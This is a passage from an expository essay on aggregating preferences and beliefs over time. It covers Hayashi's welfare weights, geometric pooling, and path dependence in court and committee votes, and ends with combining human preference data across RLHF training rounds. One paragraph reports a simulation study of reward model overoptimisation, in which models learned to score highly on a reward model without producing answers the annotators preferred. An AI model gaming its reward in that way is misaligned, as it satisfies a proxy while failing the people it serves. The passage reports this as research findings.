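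Suppose the treat is worth 1, the initial weights are ½ each, and $\lambda = 1$. If Abigail wins, Benjamin has missed ½ × 1 = 0.5 and Abigail has missed nothing. Her weight rises to 1/(1 + $e^{-0.5}$), or 0.622, and his falls to 0.378. Inequality aversion falls to ½. The mother's options now score as follows.

| After Abigail wins | Score | Chances seen from before the toss (Abigail, Benjamin) |
|---|---|---|
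| Give her the treat | −0.755 | (½, ½) |
| Toss again | −0.779 | (¼, ¾) |
| Give it to Benjamin | −0.851 | (0, 1) |

The rule therefore supports the mother, but only because the first toss was fair. Suppose the coin had been weighted to give Abigail an 80 per cent chance. After she won, the best option would be a second draw that gave her a 62.5 per cent chance of keeping the treat, because her overall chance would then be 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

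Hayashi also gives Benjamin a better argument than the one in Machina's story. Benjamin can argue that if he had won, Abigail could have demanded another toss on the same grounds and their mother would have agreed, so she should toss again for him. The mother's decision after heads then depends on what she would have done after tails, which depends in turn on what she would do after heads. Hayashi avoids this circularity by treating the unrealised outcome as a commitment.

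The answer depends on what the mother was committed to doing if Benjamin won. Suppose she really would have tossed again. Each child would then have missed ½ × ½ = 0.25, so their weights remain equal. Tossing again still scores −0.779, but giving Abigail the treat now scores −0.803, so Benjamin is right. The mother can fairly reply "You had your chance" only if she would have said the same to Abigail. The rule ranks a policy of one toss and a policy of two equally, since both give each child an even chance, but it rules out a second toss that only one child can demand.

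The rule uses only each person's expected utility, so it does not account for how equal the outcomes are. The mother's coin toss scores the same as one that gives both children a treat on heads and neither on tails, because each child has an even chance of a treat in both cases. But a mother who dreads watching one child eat while the other cries might well prefer the second.

The fall in $\lambda$ is as hard to accept for rare events as for distant years. Suppose a flood has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the village, and Anna and Ben would fare equally well without one. If the flood comes, $\lambda$ drops from 1 to 0.01 and society again prefers (9, 1) to (4, 4), because the gap of 8 amounted to only 0.08 in expected utility before the flood. Adler and Sanchirico, whom Mongin and Pivato quote, would reject this reasoning because they want policymakers to focus on "the prospects for equity,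 not the equity of prospects". In practice, that means spending more to prevent disasters that pose a small risk to everyone but severely harm a few.

### When people expected different things

If people disagree about how likely an event was, Hayashi's additive weights must change too. After event $E$, each person's weight is multiplied by the probability that person gave to $E$, and the weights are then rescaled. In the exponential family, each person's $\lambda_i$ is multiplied by it instead. (Hayashi's Proposition 8, which keeps the additive weights constant, repeats his slip about discounting.)

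After rain, Anna's weight is therefore 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2, so society doesn't take back her winnings. The same rule is harder on Grasshopper if he merely misjudged the winter. Suppose Ant gave a harsh winter a 90 per cent chance and Grasshopper gave it 10 per cent. When it arrives, their additive weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Because Grasshopper thought a harsh winter was unlikely, society now gives him food only if it is worth more than nine times as much to him as to Ant.

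This follows from respecting everyone's preferences as they stood before the winter, even when they rested on mistaken forecasts. Mongin called agreement based on conflicting forecasts "spurious unanimity" and questioned whether it deserves such respect. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel, largely because each is confident of winning. At least one of them is wrong, and a friend might reasonably try to stop them.

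To overrule the gentlemen, a group needs its own estimate of who would win. It can get one by pooling its members' probabilities, but it must then decide whether to pool them before or after learning something new.

### Averaging before or after the news

Suppose there are three possible states of the world, and Anna and Ben learn that the third is false. Each updates by Bayes' rule, dropping that state and rescaling the other two probabilities to add up to one.

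| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 1 after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.667 if they average first, 0.625 if they update first |
| Geometric pooling | 0.388 | 0.224 | 0.388 | 0.634 in either order |

Averaging first produces a higher figure because Anna gave states 1 and 2 a total probability of 0.8, while Ben gave them only 0.4. Updating the average therefore gives her updated probability twice the weight of his, so the result is ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.667. If they update first, the average weights them equally.

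A group that always averages its members' current beliefs is easy to exploit. Before learning whether state 3 is true, it would pay 0.66 for a ticket that pays 1 in state 1 and is refunded in state 3. If it then learns that state 3 is false, it would sell the ticket back for 0.63, losing 0.03. If state 3 is true, it gets its money back and gains nothing.

Geometric pooling multiplies the members' probabilities for each state, takes a root (the square root for two people) and rescales the results to add up to one. Pooling before or after updating gives the same result, because updating doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the states that remain possible. Both before and after the news, Anna thinks state 1 is three times as likely as state 2 and Ben thinks they are equally likely, so the pooled ratio stays at √3 to 1.

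The example of the two gentlemen shows how this can affect a decision. Dietrich's group averages the two men's utilities, which gives not fighting a value of 0, and then calculates the value of a duel. The new information is that the second gentleman doesn't have a superior weapon.

| How the group forms its beliefs | Value of a duel before the news | Value after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Averages once, then updates | −0.75 | 0.08 |
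| Averages again after the news | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Pools geometrically | −0.74 | 0.01 |

A group that averages its members' beliefs would plan to allow the duel if this news arrived, but once the news came it would average again and forbid the duel. With geometric pooling, the group carries out its plan. Before the news, the group overrules both gentlemen in every row, because the first would lose so much by dying.

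### Dietrich's theorem and its price

Dietrich proves that geometric pooling is the only way to avoid such reversals under three conditions on how a group combines its members' beliefs and values. The first is dynamic rationality, which requires the group's new ranking, formed from its members' updated beliefs, to equal its old ranking updated by Bayes' rule. The second is a weak Pareto condition, under which the group must be indifferent between two options if all its members are indifferent and share exactly the same beliefs. The third is that small changes in individual beliefs never make the group's ranking jump. The group's utilities and probabilities must then take the form

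$$u(x) = c + \sum_i w_i u_i(x), \qquad p(s) = k \prod_i p_i(s)^{b_i}$$

where the $b_i$ are non-negative and add up to one, $k$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. A member can have one weight for values, $w_i$, and another for beliefs, $b_i$. The weights may depend on people's values but not on their beliefs. The theorem excludes the case of exactly two states, where any news that rules one out leaves nothing uncertain and plain averaging is also dynamically rational.

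Geometric pooling can also use evidence that only some members have. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 for three states. One then learns that the third state is false, and the other learns that the first is false. Together, they know that the second state is true. Averaging their updated beliefs gives it a probability of 0.04, while geometric pooling gives it 1, because a zero from either person rules out a state. This also means that one overconfident member can rule out the true state by giving it a probability of zero.

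The table for Anna and Ben shows another drawback of geometric pooling. Both give state 2 a probability of 0.2, but pooling gives it 0.224. The group would pay 0.21 for a ticket that pays 1 in state 2, although both members think that price is too high. This violates a Pareto condition proposed by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, which applies to options that depend only on events whose probability everyone agrees on. Their condition leads to averaging both beliefs and values.

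Dietrich replies that such agreement can be spurious. Suppose everyone believes that leaving the EU will harm Britain's economy. Some believe it because they think government advisers said so and were right, while others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. The reply is fair in this case, but the group would have to abandon the shared estimate even if its members had reached it for the same reasons.

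The result of geometric pooling also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If Anna and Ben treat states 1 and 2 as one, the pooled probability of state 3 falls from 0.388 to 0.380, whereas the average stays at 0.4. Dietrich replies that people's own beliefs shift when they become aware of finer distinctions, so averaging isn't stable in practice either.

### Should the order matter?

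Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that a difference between the two orders can be justified, whereas dynamic rationality treats any such difference as a defect. In one example, two experts, Alice and Bob, assess a possible disease outbreak. Alice assigns a probability of 0.9 to no outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain that it is mild, and Bob is still certain that it is severe.

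Someone who trusts both experts equally and hears only these updated opinions will think each is equally likely to be right. But the original forecasts show that Alice thought an outbreak unlikely, which is a reason to trust her less. Averaging the forecasts before updating takes this into account and gives a mild outbreak a probability of only 0.09.

Dietrich's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires at least one state that everyone considers possible. But Yang's objection still applies if we make the probabilities less extreme.

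| | No outbreak | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

After news of an outbreak, geometric pooling gives mild and severe outbreaks a probability of one half each, whether the group pools or updates first. Bob had thought an outbreak nine times as likely as Alice had, but geometric pooling gives his opinion no extra weight for that. If the group instead averages the probabilities and then updates, a mild outbreak gets a probability of 0.18.

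How far to downgrade Alice is a harder question. In Yang's original example, averaging first cuts her weight from one half to one eleventh after a single poor forecast. That makes sense if only one expert has the right model of the disease, but less sense if each has some of the evidence, as in Mongin and Pivato's example.

Yang therefore requires the order to be irrelevant only when the experts agreed on the probability of every state that the news rules out. In that case, the news gives no reason to trust one expert more than another. This weaker requirement leads to averaging with fixed weights when combined with a standard axiom of expected utility theory and two conditions that make the group respect its experts' agreement. If the order must never matter, the same two conditions allow only a dictatorship, in which the group adopts one expert's beliefs. Geometric pooling avoids dictatorship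 because it violates those conditions, as the ticket on state 2 shows.

Averaging and consistency are compatible if the group keeps a record. Anna and Ben could start with equal weights and change them to ⅔ and ⅓ after learning that state 3 is false. Averaging their updated beliefs with these weights gives 0.667, the same as averaging first and then updating. The new weights are those of Hayashi's additive rule. Dietrich shows that weights based only on people's current beliefs and values can't ensure this consistency unless one person gets all the weight. Current beliefs don't show who had thought the news more likely, so the group has to remember either the original forecasts or the weights derived from them.

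No record is necessary when everyone had given the news the same probability. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consensus in Motion* that averaging before updating then gives the same result as averaging afterwards. In their example, three people consider the claims that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions, and that the country needs an immigration policy that attracts more skilled workers. All three give the first claim a probability of 0.7, but they give the second 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. If they learn that the first claim is true, their pooled probability for the second is 0.667 in either order. If they learn instead that the second is true, their pooled probability for the first is 0.824 if they average first and 0.833 if they update first.

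Gordienko and colleagues use "common ground" to mean the claims on which everyone agrees. They show that learning one of these claims preserves agreement on the rest, so the result holds over several rounds of news. For this to work, the members must agree in advance on the probability of every claim they might learn, and also on how likely those claims are to be true together.

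## When earlier verdicts limit later ones

A group that pools probabilities can revise its judgment by small amounts, but a court usually has to answer yes or no, and its answers to different questions can contradict each other. The court can avoid contradictions by treating its earlier rulings as binding, but then the order in which it hears the questions may determine who wins.

### Three judges and a contract

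*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) describes a problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified in courts with several judges. A plaintiff should win if and only if she had a contract with the defendant (p) and the defendant breached it (q). Judge 3 thinks there was no contract but that the defendant's conduct would have breached one.

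| | p: there was a contract | q: the defendant breached it | "p and q": the plaintiff wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. Suppose the court votes on the three questions at separate hearings and must follow its earlier rulings whenever they settle the current question. If it votes on p and on q before "p and q", it accepts both and must find for the plaintiff, although two of the three judges think she should lose. If it starts with "p and q", it finds for the defendant. It then accepts whichever of p and q comes next and has to reject the other, although two of the three judges accept it.

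There are six possible orders, but the result depends only on which question comes last.

| Last question | p | q | "p and q" | Judge who agrees with every ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Judge 1 |
| q | Yes | No | No | Judge 2 |
| p | No | Yes | No | Judge 3 |

The first two rulings settle the answer at the last hearing, so the court rules against the majority of its judges on that question. Any judge who could choose the order of the hearings could make the court agree with her on everything.

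### When the order matters

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2004) gives a general account of such cases. A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order in which a group considers the questions. In the model, a group checks at each step whether the propositions it has already accepted imply an answer. If they do, it adopts that answer. If not, it decides the question separately, for instance by majority vote. Answers reached this way never contradict each other.

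In a 2002 working paper of the same title, List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule and suggests precedent might be an example of it. A group may also follow its past decisions because it would otherwise lose credibility or because reversing them would cost too much.

The working paper applies the rule to a government of three, adapting an example by the philosopher Philip Pettit. The members all agree that they can afford any two of the spending increases below without raising taxes, but not all three.

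| | More for education | More for health care | More for defence | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the government votes on taxes in January, it rules out an increase. It then approves more money for education in February and for health care in March, and has to refuse the increase for defence in April. If it votes on spending first, it approves all three increases and then has to raise taxes. In the court, at least one judge agreed with each possible set of rulings, but here the spending votes commit the government to a tax increase that every member opposes.

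Someone who sets the agenda and cares most about defence would therefore put taxes last. Member 3 can get the same defence budget without controlling the agenda. If taxes come first, she can vote against health care in March, although she supports it. Health care then loses two to one, leaving room for defence in April. List proves that nobody can gain by misrepresenting their views in this way if every order would produce the same outcome. The proof assumes that extra support never turns a yes into a no, and that people never prefer an outcome further from their own views.

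List shows that the order can determine whether a group accepts or rejects a proposition exactly when the group's separate views imply both the proposition and its negation. In the court, the majorities for p and q imply that the plaintiff should win, while the majority vote on the verdict goes against her.

An individual can have the same problem. List imagines someone who thinks young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this rules out compulsory national service. He also thinks national service reduces crime, and that this justifies it. His conclusion depends on which argument he considers first. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses the model to explain framing effects. A person can avoid the problem by making his views consistent, but a group can have it even when each member's views are consistent.

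List proves that a group can't rule out order effects if it allows its members any complete and consistent combination of views, gives everyone equal weight, uses the same voting rule for each question, and always reaches a verdict. Many combinations of views produce no order effects, but under any such rule some do.

One option is to require a larger majority. If three questions are connected like the court's, requiring more than two thirds of the votes is enough to prevent contradictory outcomes. In a court of three this means unanimity, so our judges would decide nothing. Larger courts could decide more, but the order might still affect whether they reach a verdict. Suppose that seven judges out of ten accept p, seven accept q, and four accept both. If the court votes on p and q first, the plaintiff wins. If it votes on the verdict first, neither side has enough votes, so it makes no ruling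 on the verdict.

The order also stops mattering if we can line up an odd number of judges so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand at one end. The majority then agrees with the middle judge on everything. If Judge 3 had rejected q as well, we could line the judges up as 1, 2, 3, and the court would share Judge 2's views. List thinks this could happen when one dimension, such as how liberal or conservative people are, explains their disagreements. But a court can't count on it, and our three judges can't be lined up this way.

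If new decisions overrode old ones, the majority would win on the last question instead of losing, but the court would have to withdraw an earlier ruling. The outcome would still depend on which question came last, because no consistent set of rulings agrees with the majority on all three.

### When everyone learns a new fact

So far, the order has mattered even though nobody has learned anything. Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, ask whether a group's yes-or-no judgments can change rationally when everyone learns a fact. Their condition, dynamic rationality, is the counterpart of the one for pooled probabilities:

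$$F(J_1|s, \ldots, J_n|s) = F(J_1, \ldots, J_n)|s$$

$J_i$ is the set of propositions that member $i$ accepts, $F$ is the group's rule for combining these sets, and $|s$ means "revised after learning that $s$ is true". On the left, the members revise their judgments before the group aggregates them, while on the right, the group aggregates the original judgments and then revises the result.

Majority voting can violate this condition even when the majority's views are consistent. In an example from Dietrich and List, p is the claim that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has passed a certain level, and q is the claim that the Arctic ice will melt by 2050. The group also considers "if p, then q". The only inconsistent combination is to accept p and "if p, then q" but reject q. The answers below are in the order p, "if p, then q", q.

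| | Before learning p | After learning p |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No, no, yes | Yes, no, yes |
| Member 2 | No, yes, no | Yes, yes, yes |
| Member 3 | No, no, no | Yes, no, no |
| Majority | No, no, no | Yes, no, yes |

Members change as few answers as they can. After learning p, member 2 can't keep both the conditional and the rejection of q, and chooses to keep the conditional and accept q. Two of the three members now accept q, that the ice will melt. But a group that revises its original majority judgments has no reason to accept q, because it rejected the conditional, so it ends up with "yes, no, no".

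### The impossibility theorem

Dietrich and List prove that the problem also arises with other rules besides majority voting and other ways of revising judgments. No rule that meets the conditions below is dynamically rational with any revision method that meets the separate conditions for such methods.

| Applies to | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Non-simplicity | Some set of three or more propositions is inconsistent, although it becomes consistent if we remove any one of them |
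| Voting rule | Universal domain | Members may hold any complete and consistent views |
| Voting rule | Non-imposition | The result isn't the same whatever members think |
| Voting rule | Monotonicity | Extra support for an accepted proposition never causes its rejection |
| Voting rule | Non-oligarchy | The group doesn't simply accept whatever a fixed set of members unanimously accepts |
| Voting rule | Systematicity | Only support for a proposition itself affects its acceptance, and the same supporters are enough for every proposition |
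| Revision | Success | Accept what you learn |
| Revision | Conservativeness | Change nothing if you already accepted it |
| Revision | Rationality preservation | Complete and consistent views stay complete and consistent |

The agenda condition is easy to meet. The judges' questions satisfy it because p, q and "not both" are inconsistent together, but any two of them are consistent. Majority voting meets all five conditions on the rule. The theorem doesn't require the group's judgments to be consistent.

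The three judges show why this holds. Suppose they all learn that there was a contract, so p is true. Judges 1 and 2 already accepted p, so they change nothing. The majority had accepted p too, so a court that revises its majority judgments also changes nothing, and it still accepts q and rejects "p and q".

Judge 3 has to change, however. She accepted q and rejected "p and q", and can't do both now that she accepts p.

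| How the court reaches its judgments after learning p | p | q | "p and q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 3 keeps q, then the judges vote | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 3 gives up q, then the judges vote | Yes | No | No |
| The court revises its earlier majority judgments | Yes | Yes | No |

Whichever way Judge 3 revises, the new vote differs from the revised majority judgments. The general proof constructs a similar disagreement from any inconsistent set of three or more propositions.

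Conservativeness is the condition to question here. It makes sense for a person, who learns nothing from hearing what she already accepts, but the court accepted p by two votes to one, so the fact was news to Judge 3. A court that kept a record of its votes could take that into account, much as a group that averages probabilities can remain consistent by keeping the original forecasts. Using that record would violate Dietrich and List's condition, which allows the revision to depend only on the earlier verdicts and the new fact.

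Dropping any one of the other conditions also avoids the theorem, but usually with a rule or revision method that nobody would want. If non-imposition is dropped, the only remaining rule accepts every proposition together with its negation. Dropping non-oligarchy lets the group copy a dictator, and dropping success lets everyone ignore what they learn.

Restricting the views that members may hold is more promising. Majority voting works for an odd number of members if we can order the propositions from left to right so that each member accepts an unbroken stretch of them, and if members revise by shifting that stretch as little as possible. The group's disagreements must therefore have a simple structure both before and after members receive new information.

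If the group's judgments must also be complete and consistent, then for practically all the usual agendas, a dictatorship is the only dynamically rational rule that satisfies universal domain and systematicity. This holds for any revision method that satisfies success and conservativeness.

### Deciding the premises first

Dietrich and List regard systematicity as the most controversial condition. A court has good reason to reject it, because the law treats the existence of a contract and its breach as grounds for the verdict. Under a premise-based rule, the judges vote only on these premises, p and q, and derive the verdict from them, so the plaintiff wins.

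To make this rule dynamically rational, the judges and the court must also revise their views in the same way. Premise-based revision updates the answer to each premise separately and then derives the conclusion again. When Judge 3 learns p, she accepts it, still accepts q, and therefore accepts "p and q". The court now accepts p by three votes to none and q by two to one, so the plaintiff wins. The plaintiff also wins if the court, rather than the individual judges, revises its earlier judgments.

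Dietrich and List prove that the two procedures always agree under premise-based rules if two further conditions hold. The group must adopt any view of a premise that all its members share, and learning the same fact twice must have no more effect than learning it once. If the premises are also logically independent and settle every conclusion, the group's judgments will be complete and consistent. The court's premises meet these requirements, but p and "if p, then q" don't in the climate example, because a group that rejects both has no answer about whether the ice will melt.

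The drawback at the voting stage is that the group ignores its members' views on the conclusion. Two of the three judges think the plaintiff should lose, but their opinion doesn't count. If the government treated its three spending decisions as premises, it would have to raise taxes against the wishes of every member.

Another problem arises when a group learns something about a conclusion. Suppose the judges learn that "p and q" is false, but not which part is wrong. Judge 1, who accepted both, has to give up one of them. Premise-based revision handles each premise separately, so it needs a fixed response, such as "reject q". But Judge 3 must then reject q too, although she already thought the claim failed for lack of a contract. If the response is to leave judgments on both premises unchanged, Judge 1 continues to accept a claim she has just learned is false.

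Dietrich and List's weaker conditions on revision permit both responses, because they apply only when someone learns a premise. Dietrich and List leave open how serious this limitation is. It may matter little for a court that hears evidence about one premise at a time, but it would be a serious defect for a committee that makes forecasts, since a failed forecast shows that some part of the committee's reasoning was wrong but not which part.

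Someone also has to decide which questions are premises. List points out that the order in his model can represent logical priority as well as time, and a premise-based rule amounts to always putting the premises first. Such a rule takes power from whoever schedules the hearings and gives some to whoever classifies the questions. Courts can rely on legal doctrine to classify them, but a government has no similar guide to whether taxes should limit spending or spending should determine taxes.

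### What precedent can guarantee

Consistency is a weaker argument for following a precedent than it seems. In the contract case, a court that follows precedent can reach any of three consistent sets of rulings, depending on which question it hears last. A judge who says that the court must now reject q to avoid contradicting itself is right, given the earlier rulings. But this doesn't show that q is false, or that the court would have rejected it if it had heard the questions in another order. There may be separate reasons to keep the earlier rulings, such as the plans that people have based on them.

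New facts make the choice harder. Dietrich and List describe two ways for a group to avoid irrational changes by voting only once. In the ex-ante approach, the group votes at the beginning and later revises its collective judgments without asking its members again. This is a strict form of precedent and resembles deriving later welfare rankings from the first one. In the climate example, the group would still deny that the ice will melt after two of its three members had come to expect it.

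In the ex-post approach, the group waits until all the relevant facts are available and then votes. Its judgment reflects what its members think at that point, but the group has no judgment to act on until then. If facts keep arriving, it also has no obvious time to stop waiting.

Both approaches give power to anyone who controls when the group votes or learns new information. Suppose an official has the carbon dioxide measurement and wants the group to deny that the ice will melt. If the group treats its first vote as binding, she can call the vote before she publishes the measurement.

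## Combining human preference data from successive training rounds

A developer of language models can't avoid order effects by collecting human preferences only once, because each new model writes answers that nobody had seen in the previous round. Annotators compare the new answers each round, and the developer has to decide what to do with the comparisons from earlier rounds.

### Matching the theory to training

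Nobody seems to have applied Hayashi's recurrence condition to training rounds, so the table below is a proposal rather than an established translation.

| In the theory | In training | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Annotators, or everyone the system affects | Poor, because the annotators are a small sample and often change |
| Round | One cycle of collecting preference data and retraining | Good |
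| Options | Possible answers to a prompt | Fair, because most possible answers never appear in a comparison |
| Social ranking | The order in which the reward model scores the answers | Good for any one prompt |
| History | What each person received from earlier models | Poor, because developers rarely have such a record |

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) would ideally count everyone the system affects and choose annotators who represent them. They also consider treating every possible setting of the network as an option, but think nobody could understand such a choice.

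The last row is the largest gap. When an annotator picks the more cautious of two answers, we learn her view but not how well any earlier model served her.

Some developers record how users react. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained models to play characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta logged, for example, whether users continued a conversation within ten minutes or gave an answer a thumbs up. But continuing isn't always a sign of a good answer, since a user may keep chatting because the last one was wrong.

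Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, define something closer to what Hayashi needs. They measure how much better off a model leaves person $n$ than a random choice between the two answers $y$ and $y'$ would:

$$U_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(u_n(y) - u_n(y')\big)\left(P(\text{model picks } y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

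Suppose Anna values answer A 4 units above answer B, Ben values B 2 units above A, and the model picks A 75 per cent of the time. Anna's welfare is then 4 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 1, and Ben's is −2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = −0.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider only one deployed model, but a developer could keep these figures from each round and use them to set the weights for the next. With equal starting weights and $\lambda = 1$, Hayashi's exponential rule would raise Ben's weight from 0.5 to 0.82.

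The difficulty is again that one person's units may not match another's. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, so a gap of 4 between the options means that Anna picks A 98 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 means that Ben picks B 88 per cent of the time. Anna's gap may be larger because she cares more than Ben, or only because she reads more carefully.

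Dynamic consistency doesn't apply to new ballots, but recurrence has a rough counterpart. We can ask whether a property the ranking had before a round would still hold no matter which ballots arrive next. The answer depends on how the developer combines the data.

### Four ways the past can enter

Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons in round 1 and in 120 of 300 in round 2. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so the annotators, their opinions or their instructions must have changed. The developer could pool all the comparisons, either counting each one equally or giving each round equal weight. The developer could also use only the new comparisons, anchor the new model to the previous one, or train on people's choices between the previous model's outputs.

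| Method | Result for A | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all comparisons | 47.5% of votes | B |
| Use only the new comparisons | 40% of votes | B |
| Give each round equal weight | 55% of votes | A |
| Anchor to the previous model | The new model picks A 61% of the time | A |
| Train on the preferred outputs of the previous model | The new model picks A 66% of the time | A |

The last two rows assume that the previous model picked A 70 per cent of the time.

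In the first three rows, A wins if round 1 gets more than a third of the weight. Pooling gives round 1 a quarter, because the developer bought fewer comparisons that week. Lambert adds that developers usually throw out a larger share of the early batches for quality problems. A round's weight therefore depends on budgets and quality checks, which have little to do with how strong a claim its annotators have.

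Pooling satisfies anonymity among ballots, however many rounds are added, because the result stays the same if two voters from different rounds swap ballots. When rounds have equal weight, each comparison from round 1 counts three times as much as one from round 2, so equal weighting can violate anonymity once a round of a different size is added. Conitzer and colleagues note that a developer might have reasons to depart from anonymity, such as giving more weight to experienced evaluators.

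Anchoring works through a penalty during training. The new model earns reward for answers that score highly, and loses some if its probabilities move far from those of a reference model. If training finds the best trade-off, the new odds are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives each answer, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The reference can be the original model, before any training on preferences, or the latest one. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) uses the model from the end of the previous iteration.

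This choice matters more with each round. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either answer, $\beta$ is 1, each reward model uses only its own round's data, and support for A stays at 40 per cent after round 1.

| Round | People who prefer A | How often the model picks A, anchored to the original | How often the model picks A, anchored to the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
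| 2 | 40% | 40% | 61% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 51% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 41% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 32% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 6% |

A model anchored to its predecessor is slow to follow a change of opinion and then overshoots. Each round multiplies the odds again, so the scores from all rounds add up, and people push the model further each time they repeat the same view. Weakening the penalty in every round doesn't reduce the influence of earlier rounds, because it magnifies the old scores as much as the new ones. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the model favours A until round 4. In practice, training stops before the model reaches the best trade-off, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its size.

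In the fourth method, people choose between two answers sampled from the previous model. If that model gives A 70 per cent of the time, both answers will be A in 49 per cent of pairs, and the answers will differ in 42 per cent. If people prefer A to B 40 per cent of the time, A will be chosen in 49 + 0.4 × 42, or about 66 per cent of pairs. If the previous model had given A 99 per cent of the time, only about 2 per cent of pairs would include both answers, so supporters of B could hardly ever vote for it.

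### What developers do with old comparisons

Meta was already collecting preference data in repeated rounds for Llama 2 in 2023, but there is little public evidence about how developers reuse data from earlier rounds. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process, and says that as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

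Published examples tend to keep old comparisons. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), the dataset grows with the preferences collected in each iteration. Meta's work on chat characters went through 15 versions of the model and, according to Nie and colleagues, trained its reward models on accumulated data. But at every update, Meta used those reward models to select a new set of example answers from the latest user traffic. Old comparisons could therefore still influence which new answers the model learned from.

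Meta's annotators also answered questions about the quality of each response. In every round, they judged whether the model had wrongly refused a request and whether it had repeated a stock phrase or pattern. The other questions changed as the models gained abilities and showed new faults, so their answers are harder to pool because annotators in different rounds were judging different things.

After launch, seven of the eight new versions increased engagement in week-long tests against a baseline. The tests compared whole models, so they don't show whether keeping the old comparisons helped.

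Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a simulation to compare three ways of handling preference data from successive rounds: using only the latest comparisons, combining all of them, and sampling from every round to keep the dataset the same size. They trained small language models over four rounds, with 1,000 prompts for comparison in each. A much larger reward model took the place of human annotators and also supplied the final measure of quality.

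Combining all the comparisons worked much better than the other methods, though training the reward model takes more computation each round. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four: the models had learned to score highly on the reward model without producing responses the simulated annotators preferred. Restarting each round from the original model was robust but limited how far training could go, while models started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

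These results support pooling if annotators' preferences stay the same. The simulation had in effect a single voter with fixed preferences, so old comparisons couldn't go out of date. The results don't show how to handle a case where 70 per cent of people prefer A in one round and 40 per cent in the next.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models themselves, by averaging their scores or by taking the lowest score any model gave an answer. Taking the lowest score resembles giving each round a veto, but Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero. Suppose the first model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0, and the second gives A 0 and B 1. Both answers then have a lowest score of 0, so they tie. Adding 1 to both of the second model's scores doesn't change its preferences, but it makes A win, and subtracting 1 instead makes B win. Averages don't have this problem, because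 adding a constant to one model's scores raises both averages equally.

### When two rounds agree and the pooled data disagree

If two separate electorates reach the same result, it seems natural that the two combined should reach it too. Social choice theorists call this property reinforcement. The economist H. Peyton Young used it in the 1970s to characterize voting rules that award points, such as the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

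Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pooled data can violate reinforcement. Suppose a developer has to choose between A and B, and annotators have compared each of them only with C, an old answer that is no longer available. In the scores below, C is fixed at 0.

| | A beats C | B beats C | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 9 of 10 | 80 of 100 | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| Round 2 | 30 of 100 | 2 of 10 | −0.85 | −1.39 |
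| Pooled | 39 of 110 | 82 of 110 | −0.60 | 1.07 |

Each round ranks A above B, but the pooled data rank B above A. Most of B's comparisons come from round 1, when C did badly, and most of A's come from round 2, when C did well. Pooling therefore favors B, because B mostly faced C when C was easier to beat. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox.

The reversal doesn't depend on C changing rank between rounds. If A had beaten C in 60 of 100 comparisons in round 2, and B had beaten C in 11 of 20, both rounds would have ranked A first, B second and C third. Pooling would still have put B first, because B would have won 76 per cent of its comparisons with C and A would have won 63 per cent.

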